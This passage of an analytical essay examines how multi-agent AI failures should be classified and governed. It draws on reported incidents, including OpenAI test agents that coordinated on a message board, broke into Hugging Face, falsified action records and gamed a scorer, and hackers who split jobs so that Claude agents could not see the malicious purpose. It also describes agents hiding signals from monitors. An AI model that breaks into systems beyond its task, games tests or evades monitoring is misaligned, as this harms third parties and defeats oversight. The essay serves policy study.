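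Agents sometimes restrained each other. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Yet the agent that vetoed it had itself found the login details and the first way to extract files from Hugging Face. Some agents seem to have treated the board as an authority that could permit or forbid actions. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

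Part of this group behaviour may come from training. OpenAI had trained its internal model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and some of that training took place while agents were already exchanging unauthorised messages. An agent that has learned to help any agent it encounters might appear to be giving in to peer pressure when it is doing what its training rewarded. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Its investigators also could not run the internal model, so they could not test what a lone agent would do with the same login details.

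### Lapse or competition

OpenAI ran every agent in the test, which is a strong reason to call the attack an accident of the company's larger system. The company also had several warnings. OpenAI reports that one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using a message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run, and they advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, removed the weakness it had found and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

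OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says the people in charge of incident response had not recognised the importance of communication between the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI might have prevented the attack on its own by keeping the tests closed, giving each agent a separate service or removing the impossible tasks. METR thought the filters for dangerous cyber activity, which OpenAI had switched off to measure the models' full abilities, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The attack therefore fails the counterfactual test for structural risk, even though no single agent could have stopped the other 699.

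Competition may have made OpenAI hurry, which would support the structural view. It hurried the engineers who switched off the brake in Uber's test car, and investigators of that crash had evidence of the pressure on them. In OpenAI's case, METR's seven questions did not cover commercial pressure, and OpenAI gave no reason in its account for its decision in June to let the run continue. METR does mention improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. If several developers make the same mistake, an industry-wide cause becomes more likely, but that cause could just as easily be a shared training method as competition.

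### What the number of agents added

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests. A badly configured test can let out one agent as easily as a thousand, so the fact that OpenAI's agents reached another company is not in itself evidence of a group effect. It therefore makes sense to ask what the other 699 agents contributed.

Some of the contribution came from the number of agents alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent working by itself has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into another company's systems. With 700 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97%, even if they never communicate. On average, three or four would get in through repetition alone. If the first to succeed tells the others how, all 700 can follow, which is an effect of interaction. The attack seems to have involved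 both repetition and interaction. One agent found the login details and the way to extract files, a second worked out how to run code on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds used what those two had posted.

The group also did things that a lone agent could not. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of completing their tasks, so that others could learn from the results. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't observe what the scorer does next. Several agents therefore left behind programs that would report to the board. Others looked for agents to recruit that had little computing budget left. One agent with a large budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

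METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even over a long run. But the milestones it lists mostly concern cheating on the test: building easier versions of the target programs, learning about the scorer and falsifying the record of an agent's actions. They don't include the first entry into Hugging Face. METR also says that the agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period it studied, and that it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

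The case for a separate category is stronger for the cheating than for the break-in. A lone agent might have broken into Hugging Face in much the same way, though probably more slowly and with less effect, but it could not have sacrificed itself to help other agents. The scope rule separates the cheating from the break-in, and a database that allows only one entry per incident would leave one of them out.

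### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group of hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

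People chose the targets and meant to steal information, so the campaign counts as misuse under every view that keeps that category. The harm would not have persisted in the same way if these particular people had stopped, which counts against the structural view. Rivalry between states does help explain why they were spying, though. The campaign also involved a limited kind of accident, because the hackers deceived Claude by posing as a security firm doing legitimate tests, and Claude then did things Anthropic had trained it to refuse.

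According to Anthropic, the hackers ran copies of Claude in groups and divided each operation into smaller jobs for separate agents. Each job looked like routine technical work, and the agents doing it could not see the malicious purpose of the whole operation. This resembles the simulated consultancy in which agents with narrow tasks ignored the ethics of the final proposal, except that here somebody divided the work to hide its purpose.

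This probably does not make the campaign a multi-agent failure. The hackers could have given the same small jobs to one agent in a series of separate conversations, and it would have had just as little information about the hackers' purpose. Dividing the information concealed that purpose, and the extra agents mainly made the work faster. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agents persuaded each other to take part or pursued a plan of their own. Anthropic is the only source for most of these details, including the share of work done by AI, and outsiders have not been able to check them.

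The campaign and the attack on Hugging Face show that the number of agents is a poor guide to the cause. In both cases, groups of AI agents broke into organisations that had not agreed to it. People running the campaign gave the agents a harmful goal and kept them from recognising it. In the Hugging Face attack, the goal that people at OpenAI supplied was permitted, and many agents recognised that they were going beyond it.

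The table sets out the verdicts.

| Case | Structural risk | Accident | Misuse | Category of its own | Fact on which the verdict turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Plausible, if another large order would have done the same | Strong for the futures market, weaker for shares | A contributing cause at most | Strong | Whether the large sale caused the crash or only set it off |
| German petrol stations | Strong on incentives, but fails the literal counterfactual test | Weak, since the owners gained | Possible, if owners or a supplier wanted less competition | Strong | Margins rose only where all the competing stations adopted |
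| Attack on Hugging Face | Unproven | Strong | None found | Strong for the joint cheating, weaker for the break-in | One company ran all the agents and could have stopped them |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Unproven | Strong | None reported | No clear case | The tests were wrongly set up |
| Espionage campaign | Weak | Limited to the failure of Claude's safeguards | Strong | Weak | People chose the targets and hid the purpose from the agents |

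## Who has to act under each classification

Two people can agree on every fact about a multi-agent failure and still classify it differently, because they use the classification for different purposes. Suppose ten companies' agents have used up a shared resource. An economist who wants to explain the shortage will probably say that each company gained by taking more than its share, which makes the failure structural. A lawyer who wants to know who should pay will look for a company that broke a contract or ignored a warning. A manager at an AI developer has to decide whether her teams should work on the problem. If training the agents differently would not have helped, she may leave it to somebody else.

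The writers who shaped the categories also had different purposes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to explain harm more fully, so that policymakers would see more places to intervene. Krueger's objection to the word "accident" was largely about responsibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides up work, so it defines its areas by abstract features, such as which actor has bad intentions, rather than by subjects such as cyberattacks.

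People can settle some arguments about whether a failure is structural by saying what they want the label for. That still leaves the factual question of who could have prevented the harm, which economists, lawyers and managers all need answered.

### What each label asks people to do

When restaurant-booking assistants leave a town fully booked, the remedy depends on how the failure is classified. If it is an accident, the remedy is better engineering. The developer could limit its assistant to one reservation per evening, or simulate a town full of assistants before release. If it is misuse, the remedy is to control access and enforce the rules, for example by suspending customers who reserve tables to resell them. If it is structural, somebody has to make a rule for everyone. Restaurants could agree to charge deposits, or a regulator could limit how many tables any assistant may hold at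 once.

Each remedy works poorly against the other causes. Suspending resellers achieves little if ordinary customers are filling the restaurants. A developer that limits its own assistant may lose customers to a rival whose assistant still books five tables. If the cause is a programming error, a regulation that takes two years to pass would be slow to correct it.

However, people can choose more than one remedy. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave high responsibility ratings to developers for nearly all the risks and to governments for most of them.

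### What Google DeepMind's plan leaves out

The structural label has its clearest practical consequence in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, which excludes structural risks from its scope. Shah and colleagues explain that each of these risks often needs a "bespoke approach", and that they are harder for an AI developer to address because they often require new norms or institutions. Any risk a reader classifies as structural therefore falls outside the plan's technical programme.

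The plan also leaves out mistakes, because Shah and colleagues think standard safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. The plan covers only misuse and misalignment.

This leaves out many multi-agent failures. The failure in the driving experiment was neither misuse nor misalignment in the plan's sense, and it would be out of scope whether it was classed as a mistake or as a structural risk. A blocked ambulance is also too small a harm for the plan, which covers only harms serious enough to significantly damage humanity. But a similar clash between agents running several countries' power grids could be severe and would still be out of scope.

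The exclusion applies to one plan, not to all of the company's work. Tomašev and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, published their proposals for networks of agents in the same year. Shah and colleagues add that much of the technical work in their plan will be relevant to structural risks. They say that if developers learn to align models to any training target they choose, governments can regulate models with "fuzzy specifications".

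A rule against taking more than a fair share of a common resource is an example of such a specification. It is hard to write in code because a fair share depends on how many others need the resource and how fast it renews. The rule could become enforceable if a model reliably followed it as a person would understand it.

Shah and colleagues' plan also includes treating a misaligned model as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring, to limit the harm it could do. Restricted access also limits what a group of agents can do, whatever its reasons. Monitoring will help less if each monitor watches only one agent, since ten modest withdrawals may each look harmless.

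None of these techniques supplies the rule. Ten developers may know how to train restraint into their agents, yet each may still gain by leaving it out. Shah and colleagues accept that technical solutions are only part of what is needed, and they call for wider agreement on standards to prevent competition from driving safety down. Their remark about relevance is fair, but a technique can be relevant to a problem without making anyone responsible for solving it.

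They also advise developers to combine the countermeasures from each area when a scenario belongs to several. This is sensible for a mixture of misuse and misalignment, because the plan has countermeasures for both. If a failure is partly misalignment and partly structural, developers who follow this advice will have a full set of countermeasures for the misalignment but very few for the structural part.

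### Interacting agents in the EU code

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Companies can meet these duties by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, or they can show that they comply in some other way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission would begin to enforce the rules.

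The part of the *Safety & Security Chapter* on severe risks (Future of Life Institute copy) uses "systemic risk" more narrowly than the *International AI Safety Report* does. Under the Act, such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. German petrol stations' pricing software would not meet this definition, however much it cost drivers, because the harm doesn't depend on advanced capabilities.

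The chapter nearly adopts Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's tendency towards "colluding" with other AI models or systems and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. A separate entry covers interactions with other AI models and systems in general. The entries are not limited to the provider's own products, so a company that signs the code should consider how its model might behave among competitors' agents.

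These entries are sources of risk, though, and the chapter specifies only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory also has to look for other systemic risks. If it finds that collusion between agents could cause one, it must analyse that risk and test for it. Otherwise, it has no further duty regarding collusion. This resembles the cross-cutting view of multi-agent failures.

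The chapter's testing rules do not explicitly require providers to test agents together. They do require tests that match the conditions in which a provider expects people to use the model, including the surrounding software, and some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Simulations are one of the suggested methods. A provider that knows its customers run the model in teams of agents would find it hard to justify testing only single copies, particularly since signatories are supposed to interpret the chapter's measures in light of their purpose. But this is an interpretation, and a company could argue for a narrower one.

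It would be even harder to read these rules as requiring tests among different developers' agents. The chapter mentions "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents, but only as examples of safety measures a provider might choose. Its drafters also assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The chapter mostly doesn't cover the thousands of businesses that might connect those providers' models to each other.

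The reporting rules deal with interaction more directly. If a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, the provider has five days from learning of that involvement to send an initial report. The provider must describe the chain of events and later analyse the root cause. Three providers whose models all contributed to one breach would each have to report it, even if none of the models could have caused it alone. However, each would investigate its own model's part, and the chapter does not require a joint investigation.

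### What developers test

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company says it meets the EU code and a Californian law on advanced AI. It covers the same four risks as the code. For three of them, it defines tiers by what "the model" can do, such as finding unknown software weaknesses without human help or evading the people who monitor it. It sets no tiers for the fourth, harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The framework's description of risk assessment doesn't mention testing several agents together, or testing OpenAI's agents alongside another company's.

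The framework's definition of severe harm could also miss some multi-agent failures. It includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "from a single incident". A crash among trading agents could cause $1 billion in losses in an afternoon. Shopping agents that overcharged millions of customers by a few dollars each could cause losses as large, but it would be hard to identify a single incident. The definition doesn't exclude other kinds of severe harm but gives no comparable threshold for losses that build up gradually.

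OpenAI also has an older set of rules, the Preparedness Framework. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The focus on individual models is common across the industry. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* described evaluations meant to bring out the full capabilities of "the model", and conditions for halting its development. In the policies that *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compared, supervision was also internal to each company. Anthropic sent high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind sent response plans to its safety councils, and an advisory group at OpenAI reported to the company's leadership and board. These bodies can stop their own company's product but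 not a competitor's. Both comparisons are too old to show what Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's current policies require of interacting agents.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to treat contact between its own agents as a safety problem. In September 2026, it published six further cases of worrying behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that in one, models used a software repository as a message board, and in another, agents working together shared files on a public website although their task allowed only local files. OpenAI disclosed both as misalignment, under a new procedure that lets any employee flag such behaviour for investigation. In this case, classifying the failures as accidents led OpenAI to accept a duty to investigate.

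Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured and defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

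The guidelines recommend that developers test their own containment by attacking it, including every service a model could reach during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had communicated through such a service. The guidelines also recommend records that agents cannot alter and alarms that can pause a run automatically. But they cover only this stage of training, not deployment, when a model would normally meet other developers' agents.

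By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a safety review before each stage of development, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also has its strongest models try to escape their test environments or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. This does test interaction, but it shows whether OpenAI can keep its agents apart, not whether they are safe when they are supposed to work together or when they meet agents that OpenAI doesn't control.

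American guidance from October 2026 follows the same approach. Three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test advanced AI agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", a term that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes to a recent executive order. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they define a control incident as one in which "one or more" agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits. The operator therefore has to act regardless of how many agents are involved.

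The definition also excludes actions that an attacker told the agents to take, which separates accidents from misuse. It works well when one operator runs all the agents. But if agents from ten operators exhaust a shared supply while each stays within its own operator's limits, no control incident has occurred under this definition.

### Tests, infrastructure and liability

Hammond and colleagues propose governance measures that address many of the cases these rules leave out. They call for evaluations of agents in groups, new forms of documentation, shared infrastructure for AI agents, restrictions on some development and deployment, and liability for harm from multi-agent systems. They also want governments to support research on the subject and make society more resilient.

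The evaluations would test for dangerous abilities that are new or stronger in a group, such as manipulating people, colluding or overriding safeguards. Hammond and colleagues also want researchers to check how well such tests predict what happens in real deployments. This matters because a developer can't test its agent against every agent it might meet. It would have to choose a sample, and next month's agents might behave differently. Competing developers may also be unwilling to share unreleased models, so a neutral organisation would probably need to run some of the tests.

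Regulators need infrastructure to enforce rules. For example, a regulator can limit each company's withdrawals from a pool only if somebody can tell which company owns which agent. A developer can label its own agents, but the labels are of little use unless other companies' systems recognise them.

Liability is the hardest part. Hammond and colleagues say more research is needed on who is legally and morally responsible for harms that no single AI system caused. Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the shared pool example, where ten companies' agents each take 12 units a day, each company can truthfully answer that the pool would have run dry anyway, so none of them pays.

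One alternative is to charge each company in proportion to how far it exceeded a fair share. If a fair share was 10 units, each company took 2 of the 20 excess units and would pay a tenth of the damage. If the empty pool cost its users $2 million, each company would owe $200,000. That would deter a company that expected to earn $150,000 from its excess units but not one that expected to earn $300,000. Someone would also have to define a fair share in advance, which again requires collective rules.

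Hammond and colleagues suggest learning from fields that already regulate many interacting systems, such as financial markets. During the Flash Crash, for example, an exchange paused trading without first deciding which trader was to blame. Such rules can limit the damage before anyone settles who is liable.

### Rules and sanctions for groups of agents

*Institutional AI* goes further and proposes governing the agents themselves through something like an institution. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training alone can't guarantee how agents will behave under real pressures, so a system of rules should constrain them while they work. The blueprint for this system, which they call a governance graph, defines who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Humans and AI agents would both help enforce the rules, and the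 system would use rewards as well as sanctions.

The aim is to make following the rules the best choice for each agent. In the simplest version, an agent that breaks a rule gains *g*, and the monitors catch it with probability *p* and impose a penalty *s*. The agent loses on average by breaking the rule if *ps* is greater than *g*. If an agent gains 2 units by overdrawing the pool and the monitors catch one violation in four, the penalty has to be more than 8 units.

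Secret communication makes deterrence much harder. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents can hide signals in prices, timing or product descriptions, where other agents will recognise them but human monitors won't. If this cuts the chance of detection to one in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 40 units to outweigh the same gain. If detection becomes unlikely enough, no realistic penalty will work, and the designers have to make violations easier to see or less profitable.

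A penalty also has to matter to whoever receives it. A fine matters to an AI agent only if the agent's goals include avoiding fines, though its principal may lose money and replace the agent. Sanctions on agents may therefore work mainly by changing what their principals do, as they would in an ordinary market. AI agents that enforce the rules might also collude with the agents they police.

Pierucci and colleagues present the framework as a theoretical foundation and a complement to training. A companion paper applies it to pricing agents that might learn to collude against consumers. The framework seems most practical where one organisation already controls the market, because that organisation can exclude agents that don't accept the rules. In an open network, the designers would first have to persuade or compel competing companies to join.

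Some developers seem willing to make rules together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body for AI safety by early 2027, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Common standards could let one company test its agents more carefully without falling behind the other two, but they would not automatically bind other developers or the many businesses that build agents from these companies' models.

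### Can a developer disown the harm?

Critics of the structural label worry that it gives companies an excuse. The developer of a booking assistant might say that its product only did what every other assistant was doing, and that the real problem is the lack of regulation. Both claims may be true, but the developer chose to let its assistant reserve five tables, and it could have warned restaurants or asked for a common limit. Hammond and colleagues list "accountability diffusion" among the ethical problems of multi-agent systems, and Google DeepMind describes structural risks in a diagram as harms for which no single agent is at fault.

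A company is most tempted to blame competitive pressure when it ran all the agents itself. OpenAI could have done so after the Hugging Face attack, but it described its models' behaviour as misaligned and changed its own procedures. A company facing a large lawsuit might blame competitive pressure instead. Krueger argued that companies can also abuse the accident label, saying that they should have known better.

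One harm can create duties at several levels. The developer can have a duty to test its assistant alongside other assistants, the business that deploys it a duty to set reasonable limits, the booking platform a duty to monitor total activity, and the regulator a duty to set a common rule if those measures fail. Similarly, a shopkeeper who leaves a fire exit locked is still responsible for it, even if the building code is bad and inspectors rarely come.

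The EU code already separates some duties from blame. A provider must report a serious incident even if its model was only indirectly involved, and under the code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The provider therefore doesn't have to wait for anyone to classify the incident as an accident, misuse or structural. Duties to keep records, identify agents and have a way to stop them could work the same way.

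When many parties share a duty, each may assume that another will act. In the pool, ten companies, a platform and a regulator could all have a general duty to prevent a shortage and still let one happen. It would be safer to give each a specific task that it can do alone. Each company could record its withdrawals and stop its agent within a minute of a request from the platform. The platform could add up the withdrawals and make that request when the total passed 100 units. The regulator could fine any company that ignored the request.
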